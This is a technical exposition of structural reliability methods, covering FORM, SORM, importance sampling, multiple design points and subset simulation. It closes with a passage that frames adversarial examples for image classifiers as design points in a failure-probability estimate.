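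SORM can fail even when the design point is unique. If the sphere has radius 3.3 and its centre is 0.3 from the origin, exactly one boundary point is closest to the origin, at distance 3. There, 1 + βκ is 1/11, so SORM multiplies the FORM estimate by √11, or about 3.3, for each direction along the boundary. With ten inputs there are nine such directions, and SORM gives a "probability" of 66, while the true value is about 0.37.

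For the ball, SORM halves the FORM estimate once for each direction along the boundary. With two inputs this gives 6.7×10⁻⁴, close to the true probability. With ten inputs it gives 2.6×10⁻⁶, which is much closer than the FORM estimate but still 24 times too high.

### How small curvatures add up

Many slight curvatures can have the same effect as a few strong ones. When every βκᵢ is small, Breitung's product is approximately

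exp(−½β Σ κᵢ)

so the correction depends on the sum of the curvatures. A single direction with βκ = 0.01 changes the estimate by half a percent. A thousand such directions reduce it by a factor of about 145. At β = 3, each of these curvatures corresponds to a circle of radius 300, so a plot of the boundary along any one of them would look straight.

Adhikari, in *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions* (2005), calls this the trace effect, because the sum appears in the formulas as the trace of a matrix. He derives a replacement for β. At a position v in the tangent plane, a parabolic boundary lies ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ² above the plane. Each vᵢ² has mean 1, so the average height is m = ½ Σ κᵢ, and its variance is s² = ½ Σ κᵢ². With many small curvatures, the height is approximately normal. The system fails when w, the coordinate along α, exceeds β plus this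 height. The difference between w and the height is then also approximately normal, with mean −m and variance 1 + s², which gives

p ≈ Φ(−β₁), with β₁ = (β + m)/√(1 + s²)

Adhikari tested the formula on exactly parabolic boundaries with 35, 200 and 500 curved directions. The formula agreed well with simulation for 200 and 500 directions. For 35, it was inaccurate at large β, where a second formula, which keeps a product like the one in Breitung's formula, did better.

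In the case with 500 directions, no curvature exceeds 0.016 and m is 2. If the curvatures range evenly from zero to that maximum, then at β = 4 FORM gives 3.2×10⁻⁵, Breitung's formula gives 1.3×10⁻⁸ and Adhikari's gives 1.5×10⁻⁹. FORM is more than 20,000 times too high, and Breitung's formula is almost nine times too high even though the boundary is exactly the paraboloid that SORM assumes. The error in Breitung's formula comes from the approximation Φ(−β − t) ≈ Φ(−β)e^(−βt), which is accurate only for small heights t above the tangent plane. Here the boundary is typically about 2 above that plane, where the approximation is ten times too high.

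This is consistent with the proof that SORM becomes exact as failures become rarer, because the proof keeps the number of inputs fixed while β grows. With more curved directions, β generally has to be larger before the formula is accurate.

### Where the failures are

The squared distance of a random point from the origin is the sum of n squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so the distance is close to √n. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 for any large n. With 1,000 inputs, the average distance is 31.6, and nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin. Almost no samples fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because the volume of a thin shell grows as the 999th power of its radius.

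Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015) describe a second effect in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*. Samples concentrate where this thin shell meets an "equatorial slab", a layer around the plane that passes through the origin perpendicular to a given direction. A sample's component along any fixed direction is usually between −3 and 3, which is small compared with the sample's length of 31.6, so most samples are almost perpendicular to α.

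With a flat boundary at β = 3 and 1,000 inputs, failures lie on average 3.28 from the origin along α, only 0.28 beyond the boundary. But the other 999 coordinates put a typical failure about 31.8 from the origin and about 31.6 from the design point, and the line from the origin to that failure makes an angle of 84° with α. Practically no failures occur near the design point, even though the density there is more than 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a typical failure.

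FORM is still exact in this example, because the other 999 coordinates don't affect whether the system fails. FORM is accurate only if the boundary stays close to the tangent plane at a sideways distance of about 31.6 from u\*, where the failures are. By the exponential formula, an error below 10% at β = 3 requires the sum of the curvatures to be less than about 0.07 in absolute value. If 999 directions share this total equally, each must have a radius of curvature above 14,000. The condition can also hold when only a few directions are slightly curved, or when positive and negative curvatures largely cancel.

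Many real systems may come close to this. Alibrandi and colleagues write that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many inputs. As an alternative, they propose fitting a plane with a support vector method, a machine-learning technique for separating two classes of points, and report that their method was more robust and accurate than FORM.

### Why the proposal must keep unit variances

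Importance sampling with a normal proposal centred on u\* also works with 1,000 inputs if the boundary is flat. Its samples lie about 31.6 from u\*, as the real failures do, and their weights depend only on the coordinate along α. This holds only if the proposal keeps the original variance in every direction perpendicular to α.

In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2003), Au and Beck found that proposals centred on design points can be used with many inputs if their covariance matrix does not differ significantly from the identity matrix, but that proposals built from random preliminary samples generally cannot.

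The reason is visible in a single irrelevant coordinate, one that has no influence on failure. If the proposal draws it with standard deviation σ instead of 1, its contribution to the weight is

w = σ exp(−u²/2 + u²/(2σ²))

The mean of w is 1, but its second moment is

E[w²] = σ²/√(2σ² − 1)

For σ = 1.2 this is about 1.05. The coordinates are independent, so their second moments multiply. With 100 irrelevant coordinates the product is 134, and with 1,000 it is about 2×10²¹. At β = 4 with a flat boundary, the number of samples needed for a 10% error rises from the usual 450 to 74,000 with 100 irrelevant coordinates and to about 10²⁴ with 1,000. Crude Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million in both cases.

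Making the proposal too narrow is worse. For σ = 0.8 the factor per coordinate is 1.21, which gives about 2×10⁸ for 100 coordinates. Below σ = 0.71 the second moment is infinite.

These formulas also explain why it is hard to fit a proposal to preliminary samples in many dimensions. A variance estimated from 100 failures is typically off by about 14%. Errors of this size multiply the second moment by only about 1.01 per coordinate, but by roughly 20,000 over 1,000 coordinates. Errors in the mean have a similar effect. If the centre of the proposal is off by 0.1 in each of 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, the second moment grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Errors in the estimated correlations increase it further.

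An analyst can safely change the variance in a few important directions and leave it at 1 in the rest. The curvature-corrected proposal called pecan does this automatically when most directions are flat.

### The dispute over the design point

Some researchers conclude from this geometry that the design point is of little use in problems with many inputs. In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) question the design point's significance for strongly nonlinear problems. They also argue that choosing a fixed proposal for a general nonlinear problem with many inputs is practically impossible.

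Breitung, who derived the SORM formula, disputes their main example. As Breitung, in *MCMC Enhanced FORM Estimates and Subset Simulation* (2020), describes it, the example has 1,000 inputs and

g(x) = x₁ + 0.025(x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²) − 20.27

The system fails inside the paraboloid, where g is negative. Katafygiotis and Zuev give the design point as (−20.27, 0, …, 0), which is the tip of the paraboloid with the sign of x₁ reversed. This sign change does not affect the failure probability.

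Breitung objects that g is −20.27 at the origin, so the origin is in the failure region. The design point is the failure point closest to the origin, so here it is the origin itself, not the tip. According to the acknowledgments of *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021), two other researchers, Broccardo and Maes, confirmed an error in the 2008 study.

The objection is correct. FORM and SORM assume that the origin is safe, so the example doesn't test them. It does illustrate how little we can learn about typical failures from the location of the highest density. The system fails when every input equals its mean, yet the failure probability is only about 7×10⁻⁴. In a typical sample the squares add up to about 999, which makes g about 4.7. Most failures lie about 30 from the origin and are also far from the tip.

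Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, studied how approximate methods perform as the number of inputs and the nonlinearity increase. According to Breitung, they found that SORM gets steadily worse with more inputs and concluded that FORM and SORM are inaccurate in high dimensions. Zhang, Xu and Zio (2025), in *A novel deterministic sampling approach for the reliability analysis of high-dimensional structures*, cite the study to support the broader claim that the design point and its surroundings become less relevant for estimating failure probabilities.

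Breitung accepts that SORM deteriorates but rejects the broader claim. In his view, poor estimates show only that analysts need better approximations and are not evidence against the design point itself. He adds that engineers usually also want to know what causes a failure. Unlike a Monte Carlo estimate, which gives only a probability, the design point identifies the combination of inputs responsible.

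His defence also relies on the theorem that, as failures get rarer, almost all of the failure probability lies close to the design points relative to their distance from the origin. The theorem is correct, but it is of little practical use with 1,000 inputs. With a flat boundary, typical failures would lie within a tenth of β from u\* only if β were above 300 and the failure probability below 10⁻²¹⁰⁰⁰. At ordinary values of β, the design point can give a useful direction and sometimes a good estimate, but almost none of the failures lie near it.

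Breitung concedes part of this in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* He writes that finding design points is not enough in high-dimensional spaces, because FORM and SORM become less efficient there. He recommends combining them with methods that reduce the number of dimensions.

### Subset simulation as the alternative

Researchers who doubt the design point often recommend subset simulation, which lowers a threshold on g in steps. If each step keeps a tenth of the previous region's probability, six steps reach a probability of 10⁻⁶. The samples that fall below one threshold are the starting points for short Markov chains, random walks that generate new samples below it. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain why the standard random walk fails with many inputs and why a modified version by Au and Beck overcomes the problem.

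Breitung argues that subset simulation has to find the nearest failure points just as FORM does, but searches only near the points it found at the previous threshold. He gives a two-dimensional example. With w = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, it reads

g = min(0.6 + 0.05v² − 0.1w, 5 + w)

By these formulas, the nearest failure point is at w = −5, and a second local minimum of the distance is at w = 6. From the origin, g falls slowly towards w = 6. Towards w = −5, it rises at first and starts to fall only beyond w = −4. In Breitung's run, with 500 samples per step, the samples moved towards w = 6, the more distant point. The failure region there has a probability of only about 4×10⁻¹⁰, while the total failure probability is about 2.9×10⁻⁷.

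A design-point search can go wrong in the same way. Starting from the origin, the search reaches w = 6 in its first HLRF step and stops there, because g is zero and the point is a local minimum of the distance from the origin. Breitung proposes restarting the search from many random points. He also outlines an "onion" method, which looks for the lowest value of g on each of a series of nested spheres, searching each whole sphere afresh. He admits this method takes more computation than subset simulation.

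Breitung also points out that the Markov chains are usually only about ten steps long, and that their starting points do not have the correct distribution within the new region. The samples therefore cluster around the starting points. He adds that the variance of the estimate grows as failures get rarer.

Developers of subset simulation have taken some of these problems seriously. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* warns users that in some cases the method does not converge to the true probability. Au, who co-invented subset simulation, worked with Yang, Cao and colleagues on *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*. The paper revisits the method's dependence on how engineers write g and proposes an improvement. Breitung's example shows that subset simulation can fail, but the example has only two inputs, so it gives no evidence that design-point methods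 do better with a thousand inputs.

Breitung also proposes a way to correct FORM by sampling. Let F be the true failure region and L the FORM half-space, which has the known probability Φ(−β). The probability of their overlap is both P(L)P(F | L) and P(F)P(L | F), so

p = Φ(−β) × P(F | L)/P(L | F)

A long Markov chain inside L estimates the numerator by counting how many of its points are also in F, and a second chain inside F estimates the denominator in the same way. The method does not need a smooth boundary.

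This method is efficient only if the half-space and the failure region overlap substantially, so FORM must already be roughly right. For the sphere of radius 3 with ten inputs, only about one failure in 400 lies in the half-space. Estimating that fraction with a 10% error takes about 39,000 independent samples, and more if successive points in the chain are correlated. In Adhikari's case with 500 directions at β = 4, only about one half-space sample in 22,000 is a failure.

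### The mean failure point

The design point shows how a failure is most likely to begin, but it lies on the failure boundary and does not indicate how severe a typical failure is. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, propose the *mean failure point* to describe what happens beyond the boundary. They first calculate the average value of g among failures:

y = E[g(u) | g(u) ≤ 0]

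This value is negative, so the surface g(u) = y lies inside the failure region. The mean failure point is the point on this surface with the smallest average squared distance to the failures on it, with distances measured along the surface. Finding it exactly is difficult, so they suggest approximating it by the point on the surface nearest the origin. An analyst can find that point with an ordinary design-point search by replacing the threshold 0 with y.

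For a flat boundary, the mean failure point lies along α at distance φ(β)/Φ(−β) from the origin, which is 4.23 for the beam with β = 4. The resistance there is about 132 and the load about 138, compared with 136 for both at the design point, so on average the load exceeds the resistance by nearly 6 at failure. For curved boundaries, the mean failure point and the design point can also lie in different directions, so the inputs most responsible for starting a failure may differ from those that make it severe.

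Broccardo and Royset compare two structures with the same lognormal resistance, with a mean of 60, but different load distributions. One load is lognormal, and the other has a heavier upper tail. The researchers chose the parameters so that both structures fail with probability 2.45×10⁻⁴. The mean failure point is 3.75 from the origin for the lognormal load and 3.77 for the heavy-tailed one.

They also calculate a *buffered* failure probability, which takes severity into account. They raise the threshold on g until the average of g below it is zero, then calculate the probability that g falls below that threshold. This probability is about 6.7×10⁻⁴ for the lognormal load and 7.0×10⁻⁴ for the other. The heavy-tailed load is more dangerous by both measures, but the differences are small.

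The mean failure point depends on the values of g inside the failure region, so rewriting g can move the point even if the boundary stays the same. The point is therefore meaningful only if g measures the severity of failure, as resistance minus load does. Hasofer and Lind had removed this kind of dependence on how g is written from the reliability index.

It is also an average, and with many inputs it can be far from every individual failure. For a flat boundary at β = 3 with 1,000 inputs, its distance from the origin is 3.28, while the failures are about 31.8 from the origin. For the sphere it is not unique, because the failures are spread evenly in all directions and every point on the surface g = y is an equally good centre.

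## Several failure modes

The part of the failure probability that FORM and SORM miss in the running example, more than a third, lies beyond the other arm of the parabola. The point (2.916, 1.036) is closer to the origin than any other failure point on that side, at a distance of 3.094, compared with 2.906 for the design point on the left. It is a local design point, and the failures around it form a second failure mode. Adding its contribution closes almost the whole gap:

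| Method | Left point only | Both points |
|---|---|---|
| FORM | 1.83×10⁻³ | 2.82×10⁻³ |
| SORM | 1.94×10⁻³ | 2.99×10⁻³ |
| Exact probability | | 3.02×10⁻³ |

Papaioannou and Straub report the same two-point FORM value.

HLRF finds one of the two points, depending on where it starts. From (1, 0), the search goes to (2.73, 3.04), then (2.90, 1.10), and settles on the right-hand point. For this g, u₂ cancels out of the HLRF formula, so only the starting value of u₁ matters. The search ends at the left-hand point if u₁ starts below 0.125 and at the right-hand point if it starts above. Searches usually start at the origin, which leads to the left-hand point.

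A second mode can matter even if it is noticeably farther away. With flat boundaries and the nearest point at β = 3, another mode adds more than 1% to the failure probability if its distance is less than 4.2. At β = 5, the limit is 5.8.

### How sampling hides a missing mode

Importance sampling at the left-hand point in practice agrees with FORM's wrong estimate, even though it uses the true g. For example, suppose a system with one input fails if u₁ ≥ 3 or u₁ ≤ −3. The failure probability is 2Φ(−3) = 0.0027. An analyst who knows only the design point at 3 samples from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1.

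A sample from this proposal falls below −3 with probability Φ(−6), about 10⁻⁹. A run of 1,000 samples will therefore almost certainly contain no failure from that side, and the estimate will be about 0.00135, half the true value. The apparent coefficient of variation is about 6%. Increasing the run to 10,000 samples reduces it to 2% but does not correct the estimate.

The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. A sample at −3 has the weight exp(9 + 4.5), about 730,000, so a single one in a run of 1,000 would produce a "probability" of at least 729. These absurd results are just frequent enough to raise the average over all runs to 0.0027. They also dominate the second moment, which follows from the formula for a shifted normal proposal:

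E[w²; failure] = e⁹ × P(−3 + Z lies in the failure region) ≈ 8,103 × 0.5 ≈ 4,050

The second moment for crude Monte Carlo is 0.0027, about 1.5 million times smaller than for the shifted proposal. Reducing the true error to 10% would take 56 billion samples from the shifted proposal, compared with 37,000 from the original distribution.

The same happens in the running example. Of the samples drawn around the left-hand point, about one in five million is a failure on the right-hand side of the parabola. A typical run of 1,000 samples gives about 1.95×10⁻³ with an apparent error of 6%, which agrees well with the one-point SORM estimate. This agreement could mislead an analyst, because both estimates in effect cover only the left-hand arm.

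Sadowsky (1996) notes in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* that practitioners usually cannot compute the true variance beforehand, so they rely on the sample variance. The sample variance does not reflect any failure mode that the samples miss.

### Dominating points

Large deviation theory seems to support this proposal, centred on the most probable failure point. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) showed that it can be worse than not using importance sampling. In some of the paper's examples the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator, in others it grows as the event becomes rarer, and it can be infinite. In the two-sided problem, for example, moving the thresholds from ±3 to ±4 makes failure about 40 times rarer but raises the second moment from 4,050 to 4.4 million.

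In all their examples, the rare event can occur in more than one way. The leading term of the large deviation estimate depends only on the most likely way, but the variance of the importance sampling estimator also depends on how rarely the proposal distribution produces the others. Their alternative estimators give explicit weight to these less likely ways.

Sadowsky and Bucklew had given a condition in 1990 under which shifted proposals work. In standard normal space it can be put as follows. Let d₁, …, d_K be failure points at distances β₁, …, β_K from the origin. They form a *dominating set* if every failure point u lies on or beyond the plane through at least one of them, perpendicular to its direction from the origin:

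dᵢ·u ≥ βᵢ² for some i

A convex failure region needs only its design point. The two-sided problem needs both 3 and −3. Given a dominating set, the analyst samples from a mixture of shifted normal distributions,

q(u) = π₁φₙ(u − d₁) + … + π_Kφₙ(u − d_K)

where the πᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each sample comes from component i with probability πᵢ, but its weight uses the whole mixture. For a failure beyond plane i,

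φₙ(u)/q(u) ≤ φₙ(u)/[πᵢφₙ(u − dᵢ)] = exp(−dᵢ·u + βᵢ²/2)/πᵢ ≤ e^(−βᵢ²/2)/πᵢ

No failure sample can then have a very large weight. In the two-sided problem with equal shares, the largest possible weight drops from 730,000 or more to 0.022, and 340 samples give a 10% error, the same number as for a single flat boundary at β = 3. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, likewise note that with two equally probable points, a and −a, shifting the sampling density towards one of them can be worse than direct simulation, while the Sadowsky–Bucklew mixture is efficient.

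In the running example, the two design points are not strictly a dominating set, because the boundary bends towards the origin and leaves slivers of the failure region on the origin's side of both tangent lines. The weights there are only slightly larger, and the mixture still works well. With shares of 0.65 and 0.35, in proportion to the two FORM probabilities, reaching a 10% error takes about 340 samples. Equal shares take about 370, so the exact shares matter little. Omitting the right-hand point raises the number of samples to about 11 billion.

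Variance can also exaggerate the harm from a missing mode. If the left threshold in the one-input problem is moved from −3 to −5, the second mode contributes only 0.02% of the failure probability, and a run centred on 3 is almost certain to be accurate apart from its ordinary sampling error. Yet the second moment is 184, over 100,000 times that of crude Monte Carlo. The shifted proposal has lower variance than crude Monte Carlo only when the left threshold is beyond −8.1, where the mode has a probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁶ and few engineers would care about it.

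The usual theory judges a proposal by its relative variance. According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025), proposals that keep this variance from growing exponentially are not easy to construct in practice. The paper therefore studies estimators whose proposals may not be optimal, including how many samples they need, and suggests new diagnostics. In the two-sided problem, a diagnostic computed from the samples still cannot detect a failure region on the other side if no sample reaches it, because the samples would look the same if that region did not exist.

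Adding some of the original distribution to the proposal helps. With 90% of the samples from the normal distribution centred on 3 and 10% from the original, no weight exceeds 10, and the two-sided problem needs about 185,000 samples for a 10% error instead of 56 billion. But a run of 1,000 samples still misses the left side 87% of the time. When a run does include a failure there, that one sample adds 0.01 to the estimate, nearly four times the true probability, which should at least make the analyst suspicious. If failures are much rarer, the analyst will seldom get even this warning.

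### Starting the search many times

The simplest way to look for more design points is to repeat the search from different starting points. In the running example, a search that starts from a random draw from the standard normal distribution reaches the left-hand design point 55% of the time and the right-hand one 45%. Ten such searches find both with probability 99.7%.

Repeating the search from different starting points works much less well when few of them lead to one of the failure points. In Breitung's two-dimensional example, where the nearest failure point is at w = −5, g begins to fall in that direction only beyond about w = −4. A starting point drawn from the standard normal distribution lands there about once in 25,000 attempts. Starting points spread evenly around a circle of radius 6 land there about 35% of the time, so it helps to start far from the origin. With many inputs,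 however, no practical number of starting points covers every direction.

Gerasimov and Vořechovský similarly object that repeating subset simulation may not help if each run begins at the origin. Most methods also discard information about the geometry from earlier runs.

A common test problem has four design points at equal distances:

g = 12 − |u₁u₂|

The four design points lie at (±3.46, ±3.46), with β = 4.90. The gradient is zero at the origin, so HLRF cannot take its first step from there. SORM gives a failure probability of 3.4×10⁻⁷ at one design point and 1.36×10⁻⁶ when summed over all four, which is within about 1% of the exact probability.

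In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung reports 50 runs of subset simulation on a function of this form. Nine runs found all four points, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single point. Breitung concludes that the method might systematically underestimate the failure probability. That concern seems misplaced for this function. The method multiplies only the fractions of samples that pass each threshold, and because the function's four arms are mirror images, those fractions are the same on average whether the samples occupy one arm or four. Losing an arm does bias a run if that arm would have contributed more at later thresholds than the remaining arms.

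*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) addresses the problem by dividing the input space into parts and using a separate threshold in each. Its test on the four-point function uses four or eight thresholds. With the same number of samples per level, each threshold is then based on fewer samples. The choice of partition also matters, because the method can still lose one of two modes that fall in the same part.

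### Bulges and exclusion spheres

Der Kiureghian and Dakessian proposed a more systematic search in 1998. After finding a design point, the analyst adds to g a *bulge*, a function that is positive near that point and zero beyond a chosen radius. This pushes the failure boundary outwards there, so the next search has to converge somewhere else. The analyst adds another bulge at each new design point and stops when the search finds nothing new.

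Trần and Staat (2014), in *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, applied this method to a frame made of three plates. The random inputs are a horizontal load, a vertical load and the yield stress. The search first found sideways collapse, called sway, at β = 3.083. With a bulge placed at that point, it found a combined frame mechanism at β = 3.240 and then beam collapse at β = 3.461.

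A fourth search stopped at distance 3.307, but this point was a side effect of the method. A bulge leaves the boundary unchanged outside its radius, so the nearest remaining point can be at the bulge's edge, and the search may stop there. Such spurious solutions can be recognized by their distance from the known points. Trần and Staat had set each bulge's radius to 0.4 times β, which is 1.233 for the sway point. The new point was 1.218 from the sway point, just inside the bulge. A fifth search also ended within the bulges, so they stopped and assumed that the frame had only three design points.

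They cite practical experience that the search converges to spurious points only when no genuine ones remain. This is a useful stopping rule, but it is unproven. Choosing the radius also takes some judgement. The sway and frame points are 1.54 apart, so a radius of 0.6β, or 1.85, would have covered the frame point and could have hidden it. A radius that is too small leaves spurious points very near the original one. With 0.4β in the running example, the edges of the bulge are about 3.10 and 3.11 from the origin, hardly farther than the genuine right-hand point at 3.094.

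Hammond, Crespo and Montomoli (2023), in *Failure domain analysis using Sliced-Normal distributions*, exclude a sphere around each known point instead of changing g. If the next search ends on the surface of a sphere, they enlarge that sphere by 25% and search again, until the search finds a point elsewhere. They work with the density of the original inputs, so the method also applies when no transformation to standard normal space is available. They stop searching when the density at a new point is less than 1% of the density at the first.

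If the limit-state functions are polynomials, a computer can also prove that the search has missed no point. Finding the best remaining point then means finding the largest number γ for which a certain polynomial minus γ is never negative outside the spheres. The computer can certify this by writing the expression in terms of sums of squares, which cannot be negative. On a two-input problem with a failure probability of 0.021, the ordinary search found five points in four seconds, and the certified version found the same five. A search with seven inputs and 15 limit-state functions took 170 seconds.

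The certificate covers only points above the chosen density, and with many inputs a region of low density can have so much volume that its total probability is still significant. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a polynomial of degree four, the main matrix in a standard sum-of-squares calculation has 36 rows with seven inputs and 5,151 with a hundred. If the polynomial is fitted to a simulation, the certificate applies only to the polynomial and not to the simulation.

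### Adding up the modes

Adding the probabilities of several modes counts some failures more than once, because a heavy load may cause sway and beam collapse together. A structure is a *series system* if any one mode is enough to make it fail, just as a chain fails when any link breaks. A *parallel system* fails only when all its components fail.

FORM extends to both. Papaioannou and Straub replace each mode by its half-space, αᵢ·u ≥ βᵢ. The variables Yᵢ = αᵢ·u are jointly normal, and the correlation between two of them is αᵢ·αⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two design points. For m modes in series,

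p ≈ 1 − Φₘ(β₁, …, βₘ; R)

where Φₘ is the joint distribution function of m standard normal variables with correlation matrix R. The same formula applies to a single g with several design points. In the running example the correlation is −0.78 and the overlap is negligible, so the two FORM probabilities can be added.

A parallel system needs to be linearised at its joint design point, the point nearest the origin at which all the components have failed, rather than at the components' individual design points. The individual points can lie far from the joint one, in regions where the other components are still safe.

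For a frame with four collapse modes in series, Papaioannou and Straub obtained a failure probability of 5.57×10⁻⁴ from FORM and 5.32×10⁻⁴ from 10⁸ Monte Carlo samples. The remaining step is to evaluate the normal integral, which becomes cumbersome with many modes. In their sensitivity analysis of this frame, whose modes seem to be strongly correlated, they needed 10⁸ samples to get a stable result for the integrals. These samples require no runs of the structural model.

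Bounds avoid the full integral. The failure probability of a series system is at least that of the most likely mode and at most the sum over all modes, but this range is often too wide to be useful. Ditlevsen's 1979 paper *Narrow Reliability Bounds for Structural Systems* gave the field much tighter ones. With Pᵢ for the probability of mode i and Pᵢⱼ for the probability that modes i and j both occur,

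P₁ + Σ max(Pᵢ − Σ Pᵢⱼ, 0) ≤ p ≤ Σ Pᵢ − Σ max Pᵢⱼ

In the overlap terms, i runs from 2 to m and j runs over the earlier modes, j < i. For each mode, the lower bound subtracts the overlap with every earlier mode, so it may subtract some failures more than once. The upper bound subtracts only the largest of these overlaps. The bounds depend on the order of the modes, and starting with the most likely one usually works well.

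The three modes in Trần and Staat's frame have FORM probabilities of 1.023×10⁻³, 0.598×10⁻³ and 0.269×10⁻³. The overlaps are 0.301×10⁻³ for sway and frame, 0.037×10⁻³ for sway and beam, and 0.155×10⁻³ for frame and beam. In units of 10⁻³, the bounds are

lower: 1.023 + (0.598 − 0.301) + (0.269 − 0.037 − 0.155) = 1.397

upper: 1.023 + 0.598 + 0.269 − 0.301 − 0.155 = 1.434

The simple bounds would be 1.02 and 1.89. FORM at the sway point alone misses more than a quarter of the total.

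The narrow range between the bounds can give a false impression of accuracy. Trần and Staat point out that the bounds apply to the linearised modes, so the exact probability may lie outside them. Their SORM estimate for the frame mode is 1.10×10⁻³, nearly twice the FORM value, while the two bounds are less than 3% apart. Both bounds would also omit any undiscovered mode.

### When every design point is known

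One important class of problems needs no search. In a *first-passage problem*, failure means that a response, such as a building's sway in an earthquake, exceeds a limit at any time. Like Bucher and Macke's oscillator, such a system has one failure mode for each time step, and the modes act in series. If the structure responds linearly and the loading is Gaussian, the response at step i is a weighted sum of standard normal inputs, aᵢ·u. Failure at that step means aᵢ·u ≥ c, where c is the limit. The boundary is flat, so the design point has a simple formula:

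βᵢ = c/‖aᵢ‖ and dᵢ = c aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖²

Xian, Cheung and Su (2025) explain in *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* that one simulation with a unit impulse supplies the coefficients needed for all the vectors aᵢ. A thousand time steps then give a thousand design points.

They also describe an earlier sampling method whose proposal is a mixture of the ideal proposals for the individual steps, weighted by their failure probabilities Pᵢ = Φ(−βᵢ). Written out, it works as follows:

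1. Choose a time step i with a probability proportional to Pᵢ.
2. Draw a standard normal vector and replace its component along aᵢ with a value from the normal tail beyond βᵢ. The system now fails at step i.
3. Count the number of steps, K, at which the response exceeds the limit.
4. Average (Σ Pᵢ)/K over the samples.

Dividing by K corrects for double counting. A loading history that exceeds the limit at five steps can arise from any of five mixture components, so it receives a fifth of the weight. Every sample is a failure, and no weight exceeds Σ Pᵢ.

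The method works for any union of half-spaces. For the three linearised modes of Trần and Staat's frame, K is 1, 2 or 3, and a 10% error requires at most 19 samples. In the running example K is practically always 1, so the method returns the two-point FORM estimate of 2.82×10⁻³ with almost no sampling error. It does not correct for curvature, because it samples the half-spaces and never evaluates the true g.

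Xian and colleagues use a similar decomposition to estimate how the failure probability changes with each design parameter. They typically need 100 to 1,000 function evaluations and can reuse them for every parameter. If the structure yields or its stiffness changes, the response is no longer a fixed weighted sum, and the formula for the design points no longer holds.

Uncertainty about the structure itself can also create several design points. *Reliability of uncertain dynamical systems with multiple design points* (Au, Papadimitriou and Beck, 1999) studies structures with a tuned mass damper, a heavy block on springs that counteracts vibration. Several design points contributed significantly to the failure probability, and sampling around all of them converged much faster than sampling around one.

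### Enumerating the points of a surrogate

Neural networks and decision trees can serve as surrogates for slow simulations, and their structure makes an exhaustive search for design points possible in principle. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2022) develops such a search using mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

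Many networks are built from units that compute y = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of earlier values. If a always lies between −M and M, a variable z that can only be 0 or 1 turns the unit into linear constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ Mz, y ≤ a + M(1 − z)

With z = 1 these constraints force y = a, and with z = 0 they force y = 0. The solver minimises ‖u‖² over all inputs for which the network predicts failure. Unlike HLRF, it can prove that the network has no closer failure point. The analyst then adds the constraint d₁·u < β₁², which excludes everything on or beyond the plane through the point found, and solves again. When no predicted failures remain, the points found form a dominating set by construction, so the efficiency guarantee for the mixture proposal holds.

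The main difficulty is computation. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, although a good solver rules out most without examining them. There can also be very many dominating points. If the network uses many flat pieces to approximate a boundary that bends towards the origin, like the parabola, the procedure may return a separate point for many of the pieces. Most of these points add little to the failure probability, so an analyst can often omit them without harming the estimate, as with the threshold at −5.

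A second difficulty is that the guarantee applies only to the surrogate. If the simulation runs used to fit the network contained no failures from some mode, the network may classify that mode's region as safe, and the exhaustive search will prove only that the network has no such mode. Arief and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation). They fit the network so that its predicted failure region encloses the real one, then estimate the probability of the larger region, which is an upper bound on p. To guarantee this enclosure, they assume that the failure region is monotone, meaning that if a set of inputs causes failure, increasing any of them cannot make the system safe. This is plausible for loads on a simple structure, but the running example violates it, because increasing u₁ from −4 to 0 at u₂ = 0 takes the system from failure to safety.

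The problem remains open for general systems. When an analyst cannot rely on a single dominating point, Li and colleagues mention alternatives such as subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which do not need gradients but typically lack comparable efficiency guarantees.

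## Applying the methods to neural networks and language models

An image classifier scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. Random noise in the image can change that output, and an analyst can estimate how often this happens the same way an engineer estimates the failure probability of a beam. Machine learning's version of the search for the design point is the search for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered very slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer.

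### Adversarial examples as design points

Let x₀ be an image that the network classifies correctly. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, so that x = x₀ + σu, where u is standard normal. The limit-state function is the gap between the score of the correct label c and the best rival score:

g(u) = s_c(x₀ + σu) − max s_j(x₀ + σu), with the maximum over all j ≠ c

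The origin is the clean image, and the failure point nearest to it is the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the network wrong. If this change has length d, then β = d/σ and FORM gives a failure probability of Φ(−d/σ). The search is feasible even with thousands of pixels, because reverse-mode differentiation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Tit, Furon and Rousset point out in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* that earlier rare-event methods treated classifiers as black boxes and did not use this gradient.

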